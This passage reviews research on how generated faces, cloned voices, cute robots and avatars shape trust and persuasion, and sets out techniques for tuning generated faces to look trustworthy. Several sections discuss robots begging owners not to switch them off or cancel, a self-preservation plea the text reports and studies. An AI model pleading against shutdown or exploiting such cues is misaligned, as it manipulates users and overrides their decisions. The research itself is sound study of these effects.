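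Participants who made the most mistakes about generated faces also tended to be the most confident. This overconfidence persists, according to Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). But hyperrealism may be limited to faces from one generator at one time. Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism in faces made by diffusion models, and their participants did better than chance at telling these faces from real ones.

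A convincing face matters most when the deception depends on there being a real person. Nightingale and Farid describe a 17-year-old who invented a candidate for the US Congress in 2020, gave him an AI-generated face, and got Twitter to verify the candidate's account. Users of a companion chatbot generally know it isn't a person, so a pleasant face may matter more to them than a convincing one.

AI can also copy a face that people already know. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people can't reliably tell such copies from real photographs, even when they know the face. If viewers already trust the person, the copy doesn't need to look trustworthy.

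### Voices

People judge voices quickly too. In 2014, Phil McAleer, Todorov and Pascal Belin played listeners recordings of strangers saying a single word, "hello". Listeners largely agreed about who sounded trustworthy, and two qualities summarized most of their impressions, roughly how warm and how dominant the speaker seemed. People therefore form an impression of a voice assistant or an automated caller from its greeting, before the conversation starts. As with faces, agreement about a voice doesn't show that listeners are right about the speaker.

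Voice cloning software copies a particular person's voice from recordings. Nadine Lavan and colleagues cloned 40 speakers' voices with a tool from ElevenLabs and reported in 2025 that the clones could sound as real as the originals, though not more so. Listeners judged AI voices to be more dominant than human ones, and some to be more trustworthy. This advantage in trust is weaker and less consistent than the one for faces.

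Ivory and colleagues used the same clones in their 2026 experiment. Each of the 172 participants heard 20 real voices and clones of 20 other speakers, so nobody could compare a clone with its original. Participants again did better than chance at telling them apart, and the clones did not seem more human than real people. People who were good at spotting generated faces weren't necessarily good at spotting cloned voices. Participants were more confident about faces when they were right, but their confidence about voices was unrelated to whether they were right. Someone who feels sure that a caller is human therefore has little reason to rely on that feeling.

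The setting may also affect how human a voice sounds. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, suggests that people are more likely to mistake an unlabelled AI voice for a human one in that context. This may be because people expect a calm, even delivery from a mindfulness guide, whereas it might sound odd in an argument between friends. If so, a company could make a synthetic voice more convincing by using it for jobs that suit its delivery.

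All the cloned speakers in Ivory's experiment were strangers reading a standard passage. A fraudster would more likely clone the voice of someone the listener knows, such as a daughter or a manager, and make it say something alarming. Listeners might notice small errors in a familiar voice, or they might be too worried to listen for them. Experiments with strangers' voices can't show which is more common.

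### Do impressions change decisions?

Economists often measure trust with a game in which players can lose money, rather than with ratings. One player, the investor, receives some money and can send any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The trustee receives three times the amount sent and can return as much or as little of it as they like. The investor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of it, so sending more implies more trust.

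Rezlescu and colleagues had 15 people play 40 rounds as investors, with 100 virtual pounds to invest in each. A computer-generated face represented each trustee. The faces showed 20 characters, each in a trustworthy and an untrustworthy version, and the investors believed that real players at other universities were behind them. They sent trustworthy faces an average of 61.9 pounds, 42% more than the 43.7 they sent untrustworthy ones. The sample was very small, but 13 of the 15 investors favoured the trustworthy faces. The result held with 20 new players, who had £5 of real money at stake and invested £2.80 in trustworthy faces and £2.00 in untrustworthy ones.

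The researchers called these features "unfakeable" because people can change their clothes or hair but can't change the shape of their skull without surgery. They argued that a cue must be hard to fake to be useful, as with a hungry chick's begging calls, but they didn't claim that these features reveal character. Image generators have removed the difficulty of faking them by letting anyone choose the bone structure in their profile picture.

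In a more realistic version of the game, 52 people could also see how each trustee had treated earlier investors. The trustworthy versions of the faces still attracted more money, but only 6% more. People invested an average of 67.4 virtual pounds in trustees with good records and 20.7 in those with bad ones, so a trustee's record made about seventeen times as much difference as their face. A trustworthy face is most useful to someone who has no record or wants to hide it.

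The 42% shouldn't be applied to the generated photographs in the Lancaster experiments. Rezlescu's faces came from opposite ends of a scale, six standard deviations apart, whereas the ratings of real and generated photographs differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale. The Lancaster participants didn't risk any money, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a gap of that size would affect what people pay.

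Van der Biest and colleagues found that how trustworthy a face looked didn't affect one kind of decision. They took faces from the same computer model, at the same two extremes, and turned them into deepfakes that moved and spoke with recorded human voices. A check with 100 people confirmed that the trustworthy faces still looked more trustworthy as deepfakes. Then 199 other people watched a cloud of dots and decided whether it was drifting left or right, while one of the deepfakes called out "left" or "right".

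On difficult trials with correct advice, participants agreed with trustworthy-looking advisers 78.3% of the time and with untrustworthy-looking ones 79.2%. Their speed and confidence didn't depend on the adviser's looks either. The researchers had planned the analysis in advance, and a further test showed that any difference was too small to matter in practice. Participants did use the advice, answering 79% of the difficult trials correctly when the adviser was right but only 61% when the adviser was wrong.

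Both experiments used very similar faces, so the different results probably come from the tasks. A trustee can profit by cheating, so an investor has good reason to wonder about their character. An adviser who calls out "left" gains nothing by lying, and looking honest doesn't suggest good eyesight. Participants could also see the dots for themselves. Van der Biest and colleagues cite another study in which people followed trustworthy-looking advisers more often, and more quickly, when the choice was a matter of personal preference. An AI adviser's face might therefore influence which sofa someone buys more than whether they believe a sum they can check. But the dot experiment used only four faces of each kind, and its participants had no money at risk, so it can't show that faces never affect judgements of fact.

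Rezlescu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people played 15 rounds with the same partner. Investors adjusted to how the partner behaved, and the partner's face made no reliable difference overall. But among partners who returned money, investors gave more to the trustworthy-looking ones. A fraudster who needs a single payment from a stranger can rely on a first impression, but a companion product that people use for months would also have to treat them well for as long as its maker wanted their trust.

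## Do machines set off these responses, and do people act on them?

Almost all the evidence so far concerns babies, animals, and faces or voices that could belong to a person. A robot's owner knows it is a machine, and that knowledge could weaken or eliminate these responses.

In *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) used photographs of 251 robots with at least some humanlike features. They asked 156 people to rate how cute the robots were, from 1 to 7, and to say what emotions they felt on seeing them. Another 152 people rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Each person saw only 50 or 51 of the robots.

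When the researchers averaged the scores for each robot, they found that people were more inclined to look after the cuter ones. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two ratings rose and fell exactly together. This is a strong relationship, especially as separate groups gave the two ratings, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. Robots that seemed younger were also rated cuter (a correlation of −0.64 between cuteness and perceived age), but how human a robot looked made practically no difference. People apparently respond to something like the baby schema in machines, and a designer can use it without building an artificial child.

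The averages hide a lot of disagreement between individual raters, whose agreement was only 0.225 out of a possible 1. This means that roughly less than a quarter of the variation in single ratings came from differences between the robots. The rest came from differences between the raters and from chance, and averaging over about 30 people cancels out most of it. The average may be all that matters to a company selling one model to everyone, but it is a poor guide to how any particular owner would respond. And since nobody answered both sets of questions, the study can't show that the people who found a robot cute were the same people who wanted to take care of it.

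People who tend to attribute minds and intentions to technology found the robots cuter and were keener to look after them, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Gender made no reliable difference to how much people wanted to look after the robots, although in Glocker's experiment a baby's cuteness affected the wish to look after it more strongly in women than in men.

The other limit is that participants saw only photographs, so the study couldn't test whether they would help a robot. The robots also differed in size, colour, limbs and much else besides cuteness, so a menacing machine might score low on both questions for reasons unrelated to baby schema. Perugia and colleagues ask for experiments that change only a robot's cuteness. They also quote a viewer's comment on the launch video for a baby-like robot called Eilik, "I WANT 10 OF THEM RIGHT NOW", but the comment doesn't show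 whether the viewer bought any.

### Do people trust a babyish robot?

If Zebrowitz's theory extends to machines, a robot with babyish features should seem honest and well-meaning. Perugia and colleagues summarise three relevant studies. Song and colleagues altered the features of a robot's face, and Chen and Jia made more and less babyish versions of five robots. In both studies, people rated the more babyish versions as more trustworthy. Berque and colleagues had participants design virtual robots. The babyish designs seemed cuter, less intimidating and more approachable, but no more trustworthy.

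The studies may disagree because their methods differ. Changing a few features of one robot keeps everything else constant, whereas designs that people make from scratch differ in many ways, which could hide a small effect. "Trustworthy" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a robot seems to intend no harm or that it will do its job properly. If babyish features help with one and hurt with the other, the effects could cancel out.

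A game with something at stake avoids some of this. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot* (Barrow and Moore, 2025), 32 people at the University of Sheffield sat opposite a Furhat, a robot head whose face is easy to change because it is projected onto a mask from behind. Barrow and Moore made eight faces, covering every combination of large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Participants played the investor in a trust game, like the one Rezlescu's team used, and decided how many tokens to entrust to each face. They never learned how many tokens they got back, so the return from one face couldn't affect how they treated the next.

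Participants invested more when the faces had round eyes. They also rated those faces as more trustworthy, giving them an average of about 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for faces with narrow eyes. Larger eyes had no overall effect on investment or trustworthiness ratings, and the highest-rated face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows. Some participants called the large eyes "very intense" or "alien in appearance".

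This fits the research on infants' faces, in which eye size alone had little to do with cuteness. It also suggests that a robot that widened its eyes to stop a cancellation might unsettle its owner, at least if its face were as human as the Furhat's. But the experiment was small and used one robot. Participants saw all eight faces in a row, so it must have been fairly obvious what the researchers were changing. The tokens were also worth little, since the prize was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers.

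### A minute with a plush robot

Besides studying trust, researchers can observe caring behaviour directly. Perugia and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that did so with robots. In it, Feng and colleagues filmed people spending one minute with each of five plush robots, and counted how often they showed caring and non-caring behaviour. Although the robots had no faces, a childlike body and an infantile voice led to more caring behaviour and less non-caring behaviour.

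Past a certain point, the gains shrank as the robots became more realistic, so a company would probably get most of the benefit from a fairly crude imitation of an infant. This doesn't rule out a supernormal stimulus like Tinbergen's blue eggs, because exaggeration isn't the same as realism.

People holding a soft toy on camera with nothing else to do for a minute will probably stroke it, so the total amount of care is hard to interpret. The differences between the robots are more convincing, because the camera was there for all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have cared for the robot if it had meant giving something up, since cuddling it for a minute required no sacrifice.

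### Switching off a robot that objects

Two laboratory experiments come fairly close to the robot that begs its owner not to cancel. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people play a game with the iCat, a robot with an expressive cat's face, and then switch it off. People hesitated almost three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither. Everyone saw the same robot, so the difference came from how it had behaved.

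In a 2018 experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, 85 people each spent time with a Nao, a small plastic humanoid robot, and then learned that they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot said that it was scared and begged them not to. Almost everyone whose robot didn't object switched it off. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot hadn't objected.

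This is the best evidence that a machine's plea can change what people do. Thirteen out of 43 is 30%, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 45%. If even 19% of a company's million subscribers responded the same way, that would be 190,000 people, enough to give the company a commercial interest in such pleas.

The robot's words and voice had more effect than its looks. People in Perugia's survey rated the Nao among the four cutest of the 251 robots, but people in Horstmann's experiment still switched it off when it made no plea. Its face doesn't move, so it couldn't add a trembling lip or widening eyes. Cuteness may have made the words more effective, but Horstmann's team would have needed to test an ugly robot making the same plea to show that.

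Pity may not explain all of the effect either. Half of the participants had chatted with a friendly robot, and half had dealt with a strictly practical one. Horstmann and colleagues expected the friendly robot to be harder to switch off, but people hesitated longest when the practical robot objected. The researchers suggested that the outburst clashed with the impression people had already formed, so some of the delay may have been confusion. Among those who left the robot on, some felt sorry for it, while others didn't want to go against what it had said. The study therefore gives some support to both explanations for an owner's hesitation, that she thinks the robot might suffer and that it feels wrong to ignore a request.

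Participants could leave the Nao running for free, and the researchers didn't profit when they did. A subscription costs money every month, and an owner who feels awkward cancelling in front of her robot can do it from another room, or wait until the next day, when the plea's effect has worn off. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with a real charge to find out how many of the 13 would have paid it.

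### Are people still polite to computers?

The idea that people apply social habits to machines goes back to Reeves and Nass. In one of its best-known demonstrations, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a different one, much as someone might be more polite about a person's work when speaking to that person directly.

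Later attempts to find this politeness have failed. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues tried with handheld computers and announced the result in their title, *The media equation does not always apply: people are not polite towards small computers* (2002). Two decades later, Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments with a desktop computer and again found no politeness. Her paper has a similarly blunt title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".)

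Heyselaar proposed that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. If she is right, a robot's owner might eventually stop feeling rude for ignoring it. But companies can keep releasing new kinds of machine, and people might treat each one socially at first. It is also possible that the original effect was weaker than it looked in the 1990s, and a failed replication would be consistent with either explanation.

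These failed replications are also weak evidence about robots, because a desktop computer has no face, doesn't speak and doesn't plead for mercy. The Horstmann experiment took place more than twenty years after the first politeness studies, with participants who had presumably used computers for most of their lives, and nearly a third of those who heard the robot's plea still gave in to it. The replications do undermine the argument that because people are polite to computers, they will be even more considerate towards an AI companion, so researchers have to test companions directly.

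### What cuteness can sell, and for how long

A cute appearance may help a machine persuade people only in some settings. According to Perugia and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found in a series of experiments that people were more willing to deal with a cute service robot for entertainment or friendly conversation, but that cuteness had no effect when the service was financial advice or car repair. Cuteness worked by making people expect to enjoy themselves, and few people seek enjoyment from those practical services.

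*Adorable interactions* (Yu and Liu, 2024) cites similar research in which customers preferred cute AI for emotional tasks and less cute AI for tasks that depend on knowledge, roughly as Zebrowitz's account of babyish faces would predict.

Attracting people's interest is also easier than keeping it. Perugia and colleagues describe a study by Maeiro and colleagues in which cuteness affected people's initial interest in a robot but not whether they went on to accept it, which depended on whether they found it useful and expected it to work well. In Yu and Liu's study of 284 participants, people were more inclined to use a voice assistant if it was cute. The two findings are compatible, because people who say they would use a product they have never lived with are mostly expressing interest.

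A company that makes its money from a single $700 sale needs only initial interest, but one that depends on monthly fees needs owners to stay, and cuteness alone doesn't appear to achieve that. Cuteness may still help the company, since Yu and Liu cite work in which people were more tolerant of a cute assistant's mistakes. An owner who finds it endearing that her robot has forgotten her name again is less likely to return it, and the maker has less reason to fix the fault. The maker then gains slightly at her expense, which wouldn't show up in a survey that covered only whether she liked the robot.

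### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human but slightly wrong, he thought, people feel uneasy instead. This drop in affection is called the "uncanny valley". If it exists, it limits how lifelike a designer can make a face before it puts customers off.

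*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that looked at both uncanniness and trust. Many found that people trust uncanny agents less, while others found no reliable effect. Some studies of the question did not produce an uncanny valley, so they couldn't test its effect on trust.

Alipour and colleagues discuss criteria for demonstrating an uncanny valley. Under these criteria, a study needs at least three levels of human-likeness, and preferably five or more. People have to rate the human-likeness themselves, and the unease has to appear specifically among the nearly human faces. Finding one creepy robot isn't enough, since its face may be unpleasant simply because it looks like a corpse. Most of the studies used still pictures or imaginary situations, and asked people how much they trusted the agent instead of giving them a chance to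 rely on it.

One study that met the criteria, by Maya Mathur and David Reichling, showed people photographs of 80 real robots' faces. People liked the nearly human faces less than both the more mechanical and the more human ones, and their choices in an investment game followed a similar pattern. The uncanny valley can therefore affect decisions about money, at least when people see only a photograph of the robot.

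People can also say they trust a machine more without relying on it more. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human. But when they had to use its advice in a task, the quality of the advice mattered and the adviser's looks didn't. This resembles Van der Biest's result with the drifting dots and is another reason to doubt that ratings predict behaviour.

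Perugia and colleagues note a suggestion from Chen and Jia's work that too many babyish or puppyish features can make a robot off-putting if it already looks very much like a human or an animal, an effect similar to the uncanny valley. The "alien" eyes on the Furhat were perhaps an example. These effects don't protect people very much, because a designer can avoid them by making the robot look like a cartoon, as most robots that people find cute already do.

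### Realistic or cartoonish?

It is less clear whether cartoons also earn more trust, and two recent studies had conflicting results. For *Balancing realism and trustworthiness* (2025), Baake, Schmitt and Metag showed 491 German adults a one-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was a man or a woman, and looked either realistic or like a cartoon. The researchers expected people to trust the cartoons more, but participants rated the realistic presenters higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence.

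The effects were small, with realism accounting for only about 1% to 4% of the variation in the ratings. The study also used just one video of each kind, so peculiarities of a single video could have affected the result. The expertise ratings suggest that this happened. The cartoon man scored highest of the four presenters (3.91 out of 5) and the cartoon woman lowest (3.44), a difference that the cartoon style alone can't easily explain. Viewers also gave the "realistic" presenters only 2.90 out of 5 for realism. Baake and colleagues found no sign of an uncanny valley, but their presenters may not have been lifelike enough to produce one.

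*Cute For A Cause* (Biedermann, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 3,200 people, on virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that advertise products on social media. Each advert featured either a humanlike or an anime-style character, and promoted either the product's practical features or its sustainability. When the advert was about sustainability, people were more inclined to buy from the anime character, apparently because they trusted it more. Biedermann and colleagues attributed the advantage to cuteness.

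Perhaps the two studies disagree because their characters had different jobs. A presenter explaining gene therapy needs to seem knowledgeable, while an advert about sustainability appeals to people's consciences. Guo's results suggest that cuteness is more useful when feelings matter more than competence. The cartoons also differed. Anime characters usually have very large eyes and tiny noses, so they are much closer to the baby schema than a presenter who has only had their skin texture smoothed.

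A robot's plea not to cancel is closer to the appeal to conscience, so the anime result is more worrying for the robot's owner. But the sustainability adverts asked people to do something that many of them presumably already approved of, and people only said they intended to buy, which didn't commit them to paying.

### What a face and a voice add to the words

Language models are already persuasive without a face. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than skilled human persuaders in text-only conversations. A company that wants to influence its customers could therefore avoid paying for an avatar, unless the avatar made the AI more persuasive.

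Research from before the current generation of AI gives some reason to doubt that seeing and hearing a speaker makes a message much more persuasive. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed more than 7,000 Americans political messages as either videos or transcripts. Those who watched the videos were more likely to believe that the events had really happened, but their opinions and intentions changed only slightly more than those of people who read the transcripts. However, the videos couldn't respond to viewers, as an avatar can.

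Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, compared text, voice and a moving avatar. Their 92 participants each talked with an AI for about seven minutes. In three of the four groups, the AI played the participant, thirty years older. One of these groups typed messages, another heard a clone of their own voice, and the third saw an aged version of their own face speaking. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice instead. All three versions of the older self made people feel more connected to their future than the neutral voice did, and the differences between the three were too small to be reliable.

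That isn't strong evidence that they were equally good. With 23 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The people who typed also saw a still portrait of their aged face, so the experiment compared a still face with a moving one and didn't test having no face. Albrecht and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a picture did appear to affect what people did with real money. Bank customers who saw an aged version of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. They also cite research in which chatbots that spoke were at first better than text chatbots at relieving loneliness, but lost some of that advantage with longer use.

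A bigger study, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), tested the effects of a chatbot's picture, name and writing style separately. In it, 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a bot with a number, and wrote in a friendly or mechanical style. The friendly style made it seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photograph by 0.20 points, while the name made no difference.

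None of these changes reliably affected how much people trusted the chatbot. But people who thought it seemed human trusted it more, with a correlation as high as 0.59 for trust based on warmth and goodwill. A researcher who had run only a survey might have concluded that a human photograph builds trust. It seems more likely that some people are more inclined than others both to see a chatbot as human and to trust it. Reani and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as a sign that human touches work indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot seems. Even with this many participants, the study could have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. A bank with millions of customers might still care about an effect that small, but it would gain more by changing the chatbot's wording than its picture.

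The best evidence that avatars do add something comes from two of the *Future You* researchers, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026). In *Whale You Go Green?*, they assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with an avatar or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars spoke aloud and took the form of a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Before and afterwards, everyone chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as shampoo and snacks.

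People who had no conversation picked, on average, 0.57 more of the greener products the second time, probably because they had worked out what the task was about. The increase was no larger for people who talked to the text chatbot, but it was between 0.89 and 1.07 for those who talked to the avatars. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn estimated that each avatar led people to choose 0.4 to 0.6 more of the greener products, out of four, than the chatbot did.

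The comparison between the chatbot and the unnamed woman is the most informative, because both had the same facts and a similarly neutral manner. The woman still had a larger effect, by 0.4 products. But she had a face and a voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing, so any of these could be responsible. Talking aloud for five minutes might make someone think harder about packaging even if the screen were blank. The chatbot was also a weak comparison, since it had no measurable effect, whereas other text systems have persuaded people easily. Greater trust doesn't explain the result either, because the Thunberg avatar had the largest effect and how credible people found it had almost nothing to do with that.

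The greener products cost the same as the others, and nobody bought anything. When the researchers asked people what share of a study bonus they would give to a climate cause, none of the avatars made a reliable difference. The average share ranged from about 2 percentage points below that of the group that had no conversation to about 1 point above it. People only pledged the money, but this was the only question where agreeing had a financial cost.

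Other research also suggests that persuading people to agree and getting them to act are different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, with a correlation of only 0.18. With only eight strategies, the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship, so the safest reading is that a strategy that changes people's attitude ratings won't necessarily change their behaviour. Supplying information helped to change attitudes but didn't explain the changes in behaviour, and the study didn't identify what did.

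Two months later, 287 of the participants in the sustainability experiment came back. This time, only the people who had talked to the whale chose reliably more green products than those who had no conversation, about 0.66 more out of four. The whale's effect wasn't reliably larger than the other avatars', and some people had talked to it again in the meantime. The experiment doesn't show whether the whale's cuteness contributed. The designers gave it soft, rounded features to make it approachable, but they didn't ask anyone how cute it was, and it also told people, in the first person, what was happening to its home and its pod.

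## Can a system find the appearance that works best?

The designers of the whale avatar relied only on their own judgement. A company could instead try many faces, measure how people respond to each, and use the results to build a better one. Psychologists already do this to study first impressions.

For *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues made about 10,000 faces with StyleGAN2, the generator that Nightingale and Farid had tested. They kept the first 1,004 without obvious faults, such as stray hands or blotches of colour. Online participants, most of them White Americans, then rated the faces on 34 attributes, which ranged from age and hair colour to "trustworthy" and "cute". For each rating, they moved a slider between two extremes, such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, which produced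 about 1.02 million judgements.

### Turning ratings into a recipe

StyleGAN2 makes each picture from a list of 512 numbers. Researchers call the set of all possible lists the generator's latent space, and each face is one point in it. A small change in the numbers makes a small change in the picture. But the numbers have no labels, so a designer can't look up which ones make the eyes larger.

Peterson and colleagues looked for a weighted combination of the numbers that would predict people's ratings. For each attribute, they fitted the formula

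rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Here z₁ to z₅₁₂ are the face's numbers, w₁ to w₅₁₂ are the weights, and w₀ is a constant. A shorter way to write this is w₀ + w·z, where w·z means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

The weights also tell a designer how to change a face. To make it look more trustworthy, she adds a multiple of the trustworthiness weights to its numbers, which gives a new face, z + βw. The multiplier β sets the strength of the change, and a negative β makes the face look less trustworthy. Putting the new face into the formula gives

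new rating = w₀ + w·(z + βw) = old rating + β × (length of w)²

The length of w is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the length is 0.5, its square is 0.25, so β must be 4 to raise the predicted rating by one point.

For example, suppose a face is described by only two numbers, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.3 and 0.4 (which have a length of 0.5), and the constant is 50. The predicted rating is 50 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 51.1. With a β of 4, the numbers become 2.2 and 3.6, and the prediction rises by one point to 50 + 0.66 + 1.44 = 52.1. That is a very small improvement on a scale from 1 to 100, and a rise of ten points would need a β of 40.

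For a given size of change to the numbers, moving along w raises the predicted rating most. But increasing β always raises the predicted rating, however trustworthy the face already looks, so the formula has no best face and the designer has to decide where to stop.

The designer can also change one impression while holding another steady. In this study, faces that looked more trustworthy tended to look less dominant (a correlation of −0.81), which might not suit a virtual doctor who needs some authority. To make a face look more trustworthy without changing its predicted dominance, she can subtract from the trustworthiness weights the part that points along the dominance weights, then move the face in the remaining direction. The more the two impressions overlap, the more she has to change the face for the same gain in trustworthiness.

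### Do the altered faces work?

A formula with 512 weights, fitted to only about 1,000 faces, could easily pick up chance patterns in the data. Peterson and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising large weights, and they tested each formula on faces they hadn't used to fit it. For most attributes, the formulas explained between 50% and almost 80% of the variation in average ratings (R²). They did badly on a few, such as "familiar", probably because different faces look familiar to different people.

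Predicting the ratings of existing faces is easier than making a new face that gets the rating a designer wants. In 20 further experiments, planned in advance, the researchers altered 50 generated faces and 50 photographs of real people along each of ten attributes. A total of 1,000 new participants saw every face at three levels: the average rating, and half a standard deviation above and below it. Their ratings rose with the intended level in 19 of the 20 experiments. The exception was familiarity in photographs of real people.

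The ten attributes included trustworthiness, which passed both tests, but not cuteness. The researchers have a formula that predicts cuteness, but they didn't check whether altering a face with it makes people find the face cuter.

Average ratings can also rise while many of the individual changes fail. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate editing system, which doesn't assume that the best route through latent space is a straight line. Fifty-four people were shown pairs of original and altered faces. When the system was meant to change how trustworthy a face looked, most of the people who saw the pair noticed the intended change for only 52% of real photographs and 48% of generated faces. For 24% of the real photographs, most people saw the opposite change. Attractiveness was easier to change, and most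 people saw the intended effect for about two-thirds of the faces. A company that needs only one face could discard the failures, but one that automatically retouched every user's avatar would get many of them wrong.

Roygaga and colleagues noticed that when their system made faces look more trustworthy, the faces also tended to look younger. They suspected that photographs of children in the training data caused this, and the effect weakened when they used only adult faces. Zebrowitz's theory would also predict the younger look, since she argued that people see babyish faces as honest. A system designed to make faces look trustworthy might therefore arrive at the baby schema without anyone asking for it.

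Small changes to a face are much less likely to go wrong than large ones. Peterson and colleagues tested shifts of only half a standard deviation, and some of their stronger alterations had side effects. Making a face look smarter could add glasses, making it look more outgoing could make those glasses round and cartoonish, and very happy faces looked like caricatures. Roygaga and colleagues got poor results when they asked for scores beyond the end of their scale.

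Large shifts fail for at least two reasons. First, the generator learned from photographs of real people and the formula is based only on faces that people rated, so both have little data on faces far from the ordinary. Second, a straight line can't represent an impression that improves up to a point and then gets worse, so the prediction would keep rising even after people started to find the face odd. Li and Liu found such a peak in trust, which declined when they pushed men's faces past the average.

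This matters for the idea of a supernormal stimulus, which depends on exaggeration. Some features can be exaggerated and still look realistic. Peterson and colleagues, for example, could make realistic faces that were much thinner or fatter than any in their collection. But none of these experiments showed that a face can look far more trustworthy or lovable than any natural one.

### One face for everyone, or one for each person?

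Peterson's formula predicts an average opinion, which, as with the ratings of robots, can poorly predict what any one customer thinks. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which people rated the same faces more than once, which let researchers separate stable preferences from careless ratings. The faces themselves accounted for less than 10% of the stable variation in judgements of trustworthiness, and the rest came from the raters. Some people trust faces more than others do, and a system can't exploit that by changing its face, but people also differ in which faces they prefer.

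The high R² values are compatible with this because they describe averages. A company could probably gain more by fitting a face to each customer. Todorov and colleagues report that a formula based on one person's judgements of trustworthiness predicts that person's ratings of new faces better than a formula based on other people's judgements. Getting enough information from one person is difficult, and researchers have tried three ways to do it.

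The slowest is reverse correlation, in which researchers vary everything at random and work out afterwards which features went with which responses, rather than choosing a feature to test, such as eye size. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (Gosetti and Jack, 2026) explains how this works with three-dimensional computer faces. (SIAs are "socially interactive agents", such as animated assistants.) The computer makes each face by randomly changing the shape and complexion of an average one. The participant rates how trustworthy each face looks, typically for about 1,200 faces. A statistical analysis then shows which changes tended to raise that person's ratings, and the researchers combine them into a picture of what that person considers a trustworthy face.

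The method can therefore find cues that nobody had thought to test. Gosetti and Jack describe a study in which East Asian and Western European men judged women's faces. Both groups preferred smaller faces with larger, rounder eyes than average, but they disagreed about complexion. The most attractive faces were neither close to average nor especially feminine, although older theories had predicted one or the other.

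A system that searches for the most effective appearance can also pick up prejudice. When White Western participants judged Black African and East Asian faces, the faces they found trustworthy had weaker versions of the features typical of each group. If a company tuned its avatars to such ratings, it would make them less recognisably African or Asian, and might never realise why they tested well.

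Gosetti and Jack want designers to use these methods so that agents work for people of every background. When their group replaced an agent's standard facial expressions with ones derived from East Asian participants, East Asian users recognised its emotions more accurately. They also warn that an agent designed around a culture's ideals could become a "super-stimulus" and gain a covert advantage in persuasion. But rating 1,200 faces at three seconds each would take a customer an hour, and few people would do that for a shopping assistant.

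Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer ratings because it uses each answer to choose the next face. After every rating, the program updates two estimates for each face it could show, the score it expects and how uncertain that score is. It then shows the face with the highest value of

expected score + κ × uncertainty

where κ controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose one face has an expected score of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while another has an expected score of 5 and an uncertainty of 2. If κ is 1, the totals are 6.5 and 7, so the program tries the less familiar face in case it turns out to be excellent. If κ is 0.2, the totals are 6.1 and 5.4, and it stays with the safer choice.

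da Costa, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization for real-time, automatic design of face stimuli in human-centred research*, tried this with 30 people. Each supplied a photograph of their own face, which the program altered to look older or younger, and happier or angrier. They rated how closely each altered picture resembled the original. After five random pictures and 20 chosen ones, the program's best guess was usually close to the unaltered photograph, which was the right answer.

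This was a sensible first test because the researchers knew where the search should end, but it was also an easy one. The program varied only two features, so 25 trials would have covered every combination of five ages and five expressions. With ten features at five settings each, trying every combination would take almost ten million trials. Bayesian optimisation doesn't need to try them all, but da Costa and colleagues didn't test how well it works with more features. They also didn't ask people which face they liked or trusted.

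A company could narrow the search by using Peterson's ratings to find a few promising directions, such as "cute", "happy" and "trustworthy", and then using Bayesian optimisation to find the mixture that suits each customer. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the method could also search through sounds, so a companion robot's voice could be as easy to tune as its face.

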